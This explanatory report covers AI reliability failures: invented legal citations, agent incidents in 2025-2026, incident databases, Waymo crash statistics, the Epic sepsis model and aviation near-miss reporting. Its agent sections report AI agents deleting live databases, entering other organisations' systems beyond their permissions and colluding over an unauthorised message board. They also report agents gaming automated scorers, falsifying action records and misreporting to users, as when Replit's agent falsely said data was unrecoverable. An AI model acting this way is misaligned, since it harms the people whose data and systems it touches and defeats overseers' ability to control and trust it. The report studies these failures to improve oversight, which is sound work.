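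Paying for a specialist product has not always protected lawyers either. In 2026 outside lawyers for State Farm, a large American insurer, admitted that eight filings had cited non-existent authorities. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* reports that the lawyer who used the AI tool wrongly believed it was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations itself. In *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a Westlaw product, and the appeals court warned that tools from trusted suppliers still carry the risk. Vaquill could identify the tool in only 117 of the cases involving American lawyers. About half of those entries named ChatGPT, and roughly 30 to 40 named a product made for lawyers.

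*AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior Crown prosecutor cited an imaginary case to the High Court in London, apparently after an internet search returned an AI-written answer. In another High Court case, a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on an invented ruling that bore a senior judge's name. *England and Wales Courts* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites the Guardian for this case, and the newspaper reported at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026.

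The errors are also becoming harder to spot. In February 2026, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left the false law in the brief. A citation lookup would not catch such errors, because the cited cases can be real.

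An invented citation does more damage if a judge adopts it. The opponent and the judge can both catch one in a lawyer's filing, but once it is in a signed order, the losing side usually has to pay for an appeal. In a Georgia divorce, the husband's lawyer drafted the court's order, a common practice in busy courts, and the judge signed it although it cited cases that apparently came from AI. An appeals court threw the order out in 2025. *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* describes the order as apparently the first known ruling in favour of someone who seemed to have relied on such citations. Langham counted four more American cases in the first seven months of 2026 in which the hallucinated material came from judges.

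## AI agents that deleted data or entered other organisations' systems, 2025 and 2026

An AI agent can run commands, edit files or browse the web, whereas a classifier only produces a label for someone or something else to act on. A chatbot's invented legal citation does little harm until a person files it, but an agent could both write the brief and file it. Each mistaken action also changes the situation the agent faces at its next step.

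In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) expected incidents to increase as more people used agents. Their examples included attackers tricking agents into leaking private information or buying things without permission. In the main cases since then, the agents were working on tasks from their own users or developers, and no attacker was involved.

### Success over 100 steps

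If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and one wrong step ruins the task, it completes a task of *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Steps in the task | 99% success per step | 99.9% success per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 36.8% |

At 99% per step, the agent fails nearly two in three 100-step tasks. At 99.9% it fails about one in ten.

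However, real steps are not independent. Suppose an agent makes no errors in nine tasks out of ten, but gets confused in the tenth and makes errors in 10% of the steps. It still averages 99% accuracy per step, but it completes about 90% of its 100-step tasks, rather than the 37% expected if errors were independent. An error can also affect later steps. An agent that misreads its instructions at the third step may carry out the remaining 97 perfectly and still do the wrong job.

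Errors also do not always ruin the task. A coding agent can run a test, see that it fails and try again. An agent that makes an error in 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten errors does as well as one that succeeds in 99.9% of steps.

Some errors cannot be corrected afterwards, and testing after the event can only confirm the loss. If one error in a hundred is irreversible, an agent that errs in 1% of steps makes an irreversible error about once in 10,000 steps, or in about one of every hundred 100-step tasks. A company that gave it 1,000 such tasks a month could expect an irreversible error in about ten of them.

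### The Replit deletion, July 2025

Replit is an online service whose agent builds software from instructions in ordinary language, a practice known as "vibe coding". The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people starting software businesses, wrote a blog post on 12 July 2025 about using Replit. He was building an application around a database of business contacts. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reports that he had worked with the agent for nine days when he told it to "freeze" the code, meaning it should change nothing. When he returned, it had erased the database.

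The database was live and held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to Dhaka Stream. On 18 July, Lemkin published screenshots in which the agent called its actions a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and wrote that it had "panicked" and ignored an instruction to show him all changes before making them.

SFist (2025) reports Lemkin's complaint that the agent then tried to cover up the deletion with made-up reports and user data. Lemkin's posts, however, suggest that the agent was already producing fake data before the deletion, and that this data hid ordinary bugs.

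The agent's most damaging false statement was that nobody could recover the data. The Stack points out that Replit's instructions for new users described a "rollback" that returned a project, including its database, to an earlier state. Lemkin eventually tried it, and it worked. If he had taken the agent's word, he might have given up on data he could recover. Steven Schwartz made the similar mistake of relying on ChatGPT's word when he asked it whether cases it had invented were real.

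The agent's confession that it "panicked" is no more reliable than its denial. A language model asked to explain a mistake produces a plausible explanation, like one a person might write, which does not establish what went wrong inside the model.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said that it should never have been possible. The company offered Lemkin a refund and announced several changes:

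- It began to separate development databases, where an agent can experiment, from live ones.
- It made the agent search Replit's documentation, which it had not been able to consult properly.
- It started work on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change any code.

Separating the databases is the most valuable change, because it works whether or not the agent follows instructions. Lemkin had only stated the freeze in a conversation, and no software enforced it. Similarly, nobody at Knight Capital had connected the $2 million limit to the system that sent orders.

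### Deletions in 2026

In April 2026, an AI agent misinterpreted a routine task and deleted the whole live database and every backup of PocketOS, which provides software to rental businesses (OECD, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, 2026). The agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 through the coding tool Cursor. The company and its customers suffered a 30-hour outage and lost a significant amount of data.

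A person could not have noticed and stopped the mistake in nine seconds, so a useful safeguard had to be in place beforehand, such as requiring a person to approve any deletion or keeping a backup that the agent's account could not change or delete. If the same account can delete the backup, the data is protected against disk failure but not against deletion by the agent.

The AI Incident Database's *AI agent system users* lists the case of Matt Shumer, an AI investor who reported in July that an OpenAI agent had deleted most of the files in his Mac's home directory while cleaning up. OpenAI had released the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the day before, and Shumer was running it in a mode that gave it a high degree of autonomy. According to a report in the database, OpenAI confirmed that GPT-5.6 had occasionally deleted users' files without authorisation and called this an "honest mistake".

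### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the safeguards its public models usually have, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which publishes figures on Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

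Services Australia, which runs the portal, learned of this almost three months later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages that the government released to Parliament.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
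| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal had a vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator have heard | 92 |

OpenAI was therefore responsible for 83 of the 92 days. It apparently did not know about the breach for roughly the first 54. It found the breach in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which it began after the Hugging Face break-in in July. The remaining 29 days, between its own record and its email, are harder to excuse.

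OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and had created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or deleted anything. This is the company's own finding, but it is plausible because the portal existed to publish statistics.

On 28 September, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for unauthorised access to Australian government websites and for its handling of the response. A government review, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, called the timeliness and method of the disclosure "inadequate". It also criticised the government's procedures, which were built for malicious attacks and did not prompt staff to ask early whether this was something new. The review considered the case important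 more for what it revealed about the country's preparedness than for its immediate effects. Stanciuc's *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (2026) reports that the government now plans a safety regulator and a duty to report such hacks.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The July case was much larger. On 8 July OpenAI started a set of cybersecurity tests with tens of thousands of agents. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model that OpenAI described as highly persistent. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but over the next few days hundreds of them worked together to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data sets.

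Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying what had happened. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

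The 1,200 agents were 6% of those in the tests if there were only 20,000, and a smaller share if there were more. But agents that found the board behaved very similarly. Over 90% of the 533 active on it at the height of the attack quickly joined in. They were copies of a few models and were reading the same messages, so multiplying their individual chances of misbehaving would have badly underestimated the risk that many would misbehave together. Sarah Breeden's worry about AI trading agents also comes from the possibility that they won't act independently.

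#### What the agents were after

OpenAI had mistakenly given impossible tasks to most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat. According to Wijk and his colleagues, the agents were looking for a general way to make the automated scorer pass them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Stealing answers seems to have been a lesser motive. Many agents had already concluded that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

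The agents also wrongly assumed that the scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify any agent that had reached the answer improperly. This assumption led at least a fifth of the agents in the researchers' data to express an interest in altering those records, and about 7% of the records the researchers examined contained small falsifications. Agents that gave a reason said they meant to deceive the scorer rather than people.

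The evidence for the agents' motives comes largely from their "chain of thought", the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Agents often wrote that the attack was unethical and outside their task, then joined it because the results would help the others. Written reasoning may omit some of what determines a model's behaviour, but here it matches what the agents did. That makes it better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, like the Replit agent's.

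OpenAI could remove non-public information from the inquiry's text, but the researchers wrote that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted. They accepted no payment and received more than a thousand complete transcripts. They did not examine earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, or the company's response.

#### Who was affected

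OpenAI says the agents compromised four accounts at four companies besides Hugging Face. CTech reports that one of them, Modal in New York, has confirmed that its systems were affected. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people who say OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after others had contained it and alerted the FBI. If they are right, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents with no alarm that warned staff in time when some of them attacked another company.

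### Nineteen cases or tens of thousands

After the break-in, OpenAI set up a web page for such incidents. By 16 October it listed 19, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most dated from May or June, with the earliest from January and the latest from 6 October. OpenAI added four cases that week and had not known about three of them until August or September.

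In one of the four cases, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had refused its first request. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet and used it to pay for something it needed for a test. This was one of the dangers that Ezell and his colleagues had foreseen. The model questioned in writing whether it had permission, then reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

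In September, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating a far larger number of episodes, in the tens of thousands. Most were not known to have caused any harm outside the companies.

The two figures count different things. OpenAI's page describes particular events at one company in detail. The larger figure covers at least two companies and includes failed attempts and some tests in which staff were trying to make a model misbehave. It also reflects the volume of testing, since the companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. At a rate of 2%, half a million runs would produce 10,000 incidents.

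Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to leave its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one experiment, where the task could not be solved any other way. This rate is weak evidence about ordinary use, in which most tasks have a legitimate solution.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 44 cases, scored for how far the agent overreached and how much it deceived. Twenty-one come from Anthropic's published model reports and three from an OpenAI blog post. A company that publishes more will supply more cases, so these counts don't measure how often each company's models misbehave. METR also found more than 100 successful cheating attempts in its own tests, but included only those it thought most interesting.

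### Persistence, rewards and permissions

People who have studied these cases emphasise different causes, one of which is excessive persistence. Developers train agents to keep trying when something does not work, and an agent may treat a refusal as one more obstacle. The Medicare agent, for example, moved on to a second government website after failing at the first. AI executives told Mills that the new models' resourcefulness makes them hard to contain, because a developer would have to anticipate every route they might try.

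Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, gives more weight to how models are rewarded in training. An automated scorer gives a model credit for success, and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned the credit. A scorer that fails to detect cheating therefore rewards it. Bengio thinks there is reason to believe this happened to OpenAI's agents. The hospital-bed case offers some support, because the automated grader did not consistently flag the unauthorised download and marked some of the agent's answers correct. Eurisko's rule H59, which received credit for other rules' discoveries, was a simple version of the same fault.

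In the Hugging Face case, some agents ran experiments for the group that would probably make them fail their own tasks. An agent that cared only about its own score would have refused, so a simple explanation based on reward does not fit this finding. Training could still have produced a general habit of working on the scorer, which the agents then acted on together, but this claim is more speculative than Bengio's.

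A third view blames weak permissions and badly designed tests. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, both developers attributed much of the trouble in their reports to minor operational mistakes that let agents go online, and to tasks that were too hard or impossible. OpenAI found that its agents behaved worst when a task might be impossible and they had plenty of time (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Some people at OpenAI consider the break-in a one-off that came from unusual tests of an unreleased model.

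The agents' permissions best explain the deletions. Neither the Replit agent nor the PocketOS agent had anything obvious to gain from deleting a database, and neither could have done so without access to it. Permissions also explain how the agents in the break-ins could reach other organisations' systems, but not why they tried to enter them. Persistence and reward are hard to separate as explanations, because training that rewards only success tends to produce persistence.

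OpenAI's remedies address more than one of these causes. It has blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, tightened its security, improved how it grades behaviour and extended its monitoring. In September it also paused training of its most capable models until it had further safeguards. Blocking the internet is the surest of these measures for tests, but it does not help customers whose agents need to be online. Grading remains a weak point. In the 6 October case, the misbehaving model was itself an automated grader, and it tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

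## What incident records can and cannot say about reliability

METR's list of agent incidents is short and hand-picked. The large public collections are much broader, but they also depend on what people chose to publish, and the totals of the two largest differ by a factor of twelve.

### Three collections of incidents

The AI Incident Database (AIID) held 1,597 incidents on 27 July 2026, up from the 1,140 reported for August 2025 in Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident, adds to an old one or does not belong. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that some uncertainty is unavoidable. For example, if a fraudster uses one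 fake video in a hundred advertisements, an editor could reasonably record one incident or a hundred.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a collection that is almost fully automatic. OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,533 events at the start of December 2026. It calls an event an incident if it caused harm and a hazard if it plausibly could. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps:

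1. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups them into events and tags the events that concern AI.
2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
3. The models also label each article separately, and if the articles disagree with the event's label, the most common label wins.
4. Another model writes the summary, names the type of harm and checks whether the event is already on the list.

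The OECD does not verify the news reports, and the labels can be loose. The entries for 1 December 2026 list the loss of American farmland to data centres as an incident and a plan to put a data centre into orbit as a hazard. Another entry combines a test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network in Britain with real attacks on the Canadian government. A breach of Canadian government networks also has its own entry that day. The OECD will probably record articles that appear more than four days after an event as a separate event, so it may count a long-running scandal several times.

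The MIT AI Incident Tracker reclassifies the AIID's incidents instead of collecting its own. According to MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, a language model reads the reports and rates each incident from negligible to catastrophic on 13 kinds of harm. MIT says the model agrees with a consensus of experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. This comparison is hard to interpret without knowing how often two experts agree, and MIT had not yet published the study.

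People caused about half of the incidents in the tracker on purpose. MIT reports that the AI systems involved were most often made to produce deepfake videos, and that most incidents involving malicious actors were frauds, scams or targeted manipulation. In many of these cases the software presumably did what its user wanted, so they are incidents but not failures. Only 2% of the incidents happened before a system's release, so the tracker has almost no events like the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test.

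A collection can also summarise a case accurately and still put it in the wrong category. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) reports that a tracker run by Axis Intelligence listed *State v. Smith*, a Nebraska Supreme Court decision, among 48 incidents involving language models. A lawyer's brief had cited two cases that did not exist. She could not explain them, but said she had not used generative AI to write that part of the brief. According to Newsroom America, the court did not determine where the citations came from, and Axis's own rules exclude judgments that leave this unresolved. The lawyer's denial does not prove that AI was absent, so the right label would have been "unknown". The same court had dealt with false citations before in *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce appeal in which the opposing side blamed AI.

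### The claim of an exponential trend

Yampolskiy claimed in 2016 that his timeline of AI failures showed an exponential trend. It has one entry each for 1959, 1982 and 1983, nothing more until 2010, then one each for 2010, 2011 and 2013, four for 2015 and six for 2016. Nine of the last ten entries cite news websites, mostly for stories from the year or so before the paper appeared. Recent stories are much easier to find than old ones, which may explain part of the apparent increase.

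Listing only the first failure of each kind makes a trend even harder to interpret, because the list would then show only how often new kinds of failure appear. What counts as a first failure also depends on how narrowly each kind is defined. For example, one 2016 entry is a Go program of world-champion level that lost a game. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue lost a game to Garry Kasparov in 1997, in a match it won, so a slightly broader category would have moved that entry back 19 years.

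Better data are available for later years from Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field that counts incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) by year. There were 149 in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, growth of about 55% a year. In TIME, Booth (2026) reports similar growth of 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. The three AI Index counts fit an exponential curve with a doubling time of about 19 months, but they are too few to establish that the growth is exponential.

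These counts keep changing. A year earlier, the AI Index had counted only 123 incidents for 2023, before editors added more cases. Comparing that first count with the 233 for 2024 gives growth of 89% instead of 56%. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* warns that a database built on media reports probably misses many incidents, and that counts for past years may still be revised. In September 2026, for instance, the AI Incident Database displayed a newly added report about a Kansas police lieutenant whose arrest had been in the news in October 2022.

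As with court filings that contain invented citations, a growing count does not show that the systems have become less reliable. Leaving aside changes in definition,

recorded failures = uses × failures per use × share of failures that someone records.

At 50% a year, recorded incidents grow by a factor of 2.25 in two years. Very different histories could produce that number.

| Possible history over two years | Uses | Failures per use | Share recorded | Recorded failures |
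|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems get worse | × 1 | × 2.25 | × 1 | × 2.25 |
| People use them more | × 2.25 | × 1 | × 1 | × 2.25 |
| Systems improve, but use and reporting grow | × 3 | × 0.5 | × 1.5 | × 2.25 |

The last history is at least plausible for chatbots, since ChatGPT had no public users before November 2022 and about 300 million a week by the end of 2024. The definition of an incident has also widened. The 2016 timeline excluded deliberate harm, which now makes up about half of the AIID, so growth in the database is not a reliable test of the original claim.

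The OECD's count is also hard to interpret. Its total rose by about 600 between 10 November and the beginning of December 2026, or about 28 a day. Anti-Corruption Report gives a monthly average of about 330 in 2025, or 11 a day, but it is unclear whether that figure includes hazards. The OECD also replaced its classification method in November 2024 and has been relabelling older events, so the new method may explain part of any jump around that date.

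Dividing the number of incidents by the amount of AI news helps to separate a rise in incidents from a general rise in press interest. An OECD presentation, *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), found that incidents had risen in number but stayed stable relative to all AI-related events, and the monitor's website now says that their share of AI news has fallen. This share is not a failure rate, because it would also fall if newspapers printed more stories about AI companies' profits. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) appropriately describes its 14 themes as patterns of media coverage.

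Yampolskiy and Spellchecker predicted that failures would become more frequent and more serious as AI became more capable. The prediction about frequency looks right if it refers to the number of reported events. Testing the prediction about severity would require ratings applied consistently over many years, and a few very large events could dominate the result.

### Failures that companies do not have to report

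Companies know about many failures that newspapers never report. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 privacy and ethics incidents, found that AI developers and users reported too little. Documents for investors are one possible place to look for unreported failures, since listed American companies must tell their shareholders about important events.

In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) examined 1,389 AIID incidents from 2019 to 2026 and matched 307 of them to 21 US-listed companies. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and special reports to the SEC for the 12 months after each incident.

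| Strongest disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about that technology or kind of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Only 84 of the 278 incidents with general language had language matching both the technology and the harm. The few specific disclosures mostly concerned large sums or formal legal proceedings, including a $304 million write-down at Zillow and a $478 million effect on General Motors from Cruise.

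Chincholikar and Chawla read all the relevant filings for 40 of the incidents in the last two groups and found no disclosure that their search had missed. They did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Companies must disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a wrongful arrest or an offensive photo label may hardly affect the finances of a company the size of Alphabet, Google's parent. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for more than three-quarters of the sample. The study did not cover press releases or company blogs, and it excluded 243 incidents because the companies involved were private.

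So the low figure does not prove concealment, but it does mean nobody can use these filings to complete an incident list. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk in their filings rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, though often in generic terms. A company can warn that its AI might discriminate without saying whether it has.

Laws written specifically for AI have gaps too. Zaheed Kara of the research organisation GovAI examined them after the break-in at Hugging Face. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026) reports that Californian officials said the event did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting. California's law mostly defines reportable incidents by death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the break-in injured nobody. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but the European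 system does not require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

Kara recommends that developers report near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use, and that outsiders investigate the serious ones. He would also specify which records developers must keep. Investigators need such records to reconstruct an agent's actions.

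### Why a failure rate needs a count of uses

Better reporting would make the lists longer and more accurate, but calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how often each system is used. Fifteen known wrongful arrests could come from a thousand facial recognition searches or a million. A system with forty recorded failures may be safer than one with four if people use it a hundred times as often.

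Driving is one of the few fields in which both numbers exist. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove themselves. American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths happen independently at a constant rate of *r* per mile, the chance of none in *n* miles is

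e^(−*rn*).

Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without a death. To be 95% confident that its true rate is below the human one, *n* must be large enough that a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had only a 5% chance of such a clean record. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives

*n* = −ln(0.05) / *r* = 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover the required distance. One death would raise that distance to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 578 million. Assessing the rates of more frequent events takes much less driving.

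| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

The same reasoning applies to the check by Chincholikar and Chawla. They found no missed disclosure in 40 incidents, so they could be 95% confident only that their search had missed disclosures in fewer than about 7% of incidents. As a rule of thumb, after *n* trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. An AI agent that has completed 1,000 tasks without deleting anything important could still delete something important about once in 330 tasks.

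The formula assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same. Carmakers replace their software many times in twelve years, and each new version could be better or worse. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before these cars went on sale. But a fleet that already carries passengers accumulates miles much faster, so its owner can compare crashes instead of waiting until there are enough deaths to compare.

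### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes both its crashes and the number of miles its cars drive. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities. They took Waymo's crash data from federally required reports and the human data mostly from police records. They adjusted the human crash rate to reflect the streets where Waymo's cars drive, because city centres have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs.

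Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than the human benchmark. The 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 99%, so it was much clearer that the cars had fewer of these crashes than how many fewer. Waymo's later update, which covered 127 million miles through September 2025, showed reductions of about 90% for serious injuries and about 80% for injuries of any kind.

An obvious objection is that Waymo's own staff did the comparison. They published their method, however, and the federal crash reports are public. Their choice of benchmark matters more. People do not report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for an estimated 32% that go unreported. Removing that adjustment would shrink an 80% reduction to

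1 − 0.20 / 0.68 ≈ 71%.

Even the harsher comparison leaves a large advantage. Serious crashes are also harder to leave unreported, and there the reduction was greater.

Insurance claims provide a partial check. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re studied 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Claims depend on who was liable, so this method doesn't count a crash against Waymo when someone else is at fault for hitting its car. The human average in all these comparisons includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and an alert, sober driver in a modern car would be harder to beat. Most of Waymo's miles in these studies were on ordinary streets, so the results are weak evidence about its safety on motorways.

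Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that driverless cars have not driven enough miles to judge their death rate. By September 2025 at least two people had died in crashes that involved a driverless Waymo car, although other vehicles seem to have caused both crashes. Two deaths in 127 million miles give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 5.7 deaths per 100 million miles. The average for human drivers is well inside that range, which supports Koopman's argument. Fewer serious injuries should mean fewer deaths, but there is not yet enough data on deaths to confirm this inference.

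Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that harms nobody. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because its cars could drive past stopped school buses while children were getting on or off. The school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded about 20 such cases and said they continued after an earlier update. None caused an injury, so they did not affect the injury rate. An earlier recall, in May 2025, covered 1,212 vehicles after a series of minor collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. The recalls do not contradict the crash figures, because a fleet can be much safer than human drivers on average and still handle one situation worse than almost any human driver would.

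### The Epic sepsis model

Some failures leave no event to report. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment matters. Epic, a large American supplier of medical records software, offered hospitals a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic had trained the model on about 405,000 patient visits at three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals used it, although little independent evidence about its accuracy was public.

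Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. They reviewed 38,455 stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. They identified the patients who had developed sepsis and checked whether the model's score had reached 6, which is within the range Epic recommended for alerts.

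| | Hospital stays | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| With sepsis | 2,552 | 843 | 1,709 (misses) |
| Without sepsis | 35,903 | 6,128 (false alarms) | 29,775 |
| All | 38,455 | 6,971 | 31,484 |

Epic's model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the disease. It flagged just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not promptly treated with antibiotics. A common measure of such models is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than one without it, which would be 50% if the scores were random. Epic had told customers to expect 76% to 83%, but Wong and his colleagues found 63%.

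The fault in the sepsis scores became visible only when someone compared thousands of them with the patients' outcomes. No incident database would have exposed it. When a patient died of sepsis after a low score, the hospital recorded a death from sepsis, which would have seemed normal. Nurses who answered a false alarm found a patient without sepsis and moved on.

Epic objected that the researchers had not followed its advice to customers to tune the model to their hospital. But tuning the threshold mostly trades misses for false alarms and does not change the 63%. A randomised trial with 598 emergency patients at MetroHealth in Cleveland is a better argument for the model. Patients whose doctors and pharmacists saw its alerts received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. A mediocre predictor can apparently still help if the staff respond to it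 well.

In 2022 Epic released a revised version. It changed the definition of sepsis, made the model rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data. The earlier reliance on those orders was a serious weakness, because an order for antibiotics often means that a doctor already suspects an infection. A second Michigan study, published in 2024, measured how much this mattered. The original model scored 87% on the same measure when the researchers used predictions from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It was 53%, close to chance, for predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, when a warning would have been most useful.

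### Near-miss reporting in aviation

Aviation has a system for learning from events that harmed nobody, which began after a crash in December 1974. A TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles Airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning those of other airlines.

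The Aviation Safety Reporting System started in 1976. Pilots, controllers and other staff send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes names and warns of hazards. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator, but the protection does not cover accidents or crimes. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and more serious incidents, and lawyers cannot use its conclusions about the cause as evidence in a claim for damages.

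Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database (AIID), took aviation as his model. In an essay on its website, he credits flying's safety record to the industry's habit of recording and analysing past accidents, and argues that companies without such a record keep repeating one another's mistakes. The PocketOS deletion happened nine months after the one at Replit, which supports his argument.

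*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes making some reports mandatory and sending them to an independent body. GovAI suggests testing a "safe harbour" that would give developers some legal protection if they reported early and frankly. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, opened a confidential site for sharing AI incidents in April 2025, but it focuses on malicious acts such as tampering with models, so it may not attract reports of agents that went wrong by themselves.

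Copying aviation would be difficult, and McGregor himself acknowledges that AI differs from it in important ways. Airlines fly a limited number of aircraft types for decades, whereas AI developers may replace a model within months, so a lesson about how one model behaves can soon stop applying. Volume would also be a problem, because companies were already examining tens of thousands of episodes from their own tests in September 2026. A body that received all of them would need a way to find the few that mattered.

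Confidentiality would also work less well. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but only a few companies build the most capable models, and any expert might be able to identify the developer from a detailed report about an agent that escaped its test environment. Aviation's immunity mainly protects individuals who admit a mistake, whereas a safe harbour for AI developers would protect companies, which could use it to reduce their liability for risks they knowingly took. Limiting it to unintentional events reported within days, as aviation does, would remove much of that danger, but not all.

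These are good reasons to start with fields where the task is well defined and a near miss is easy to recognise. Clear examples are a robotaxi passing a stopped school bus and an agent entering a system without permission. A near miss is much harder to define for a chatbot that writes poems.

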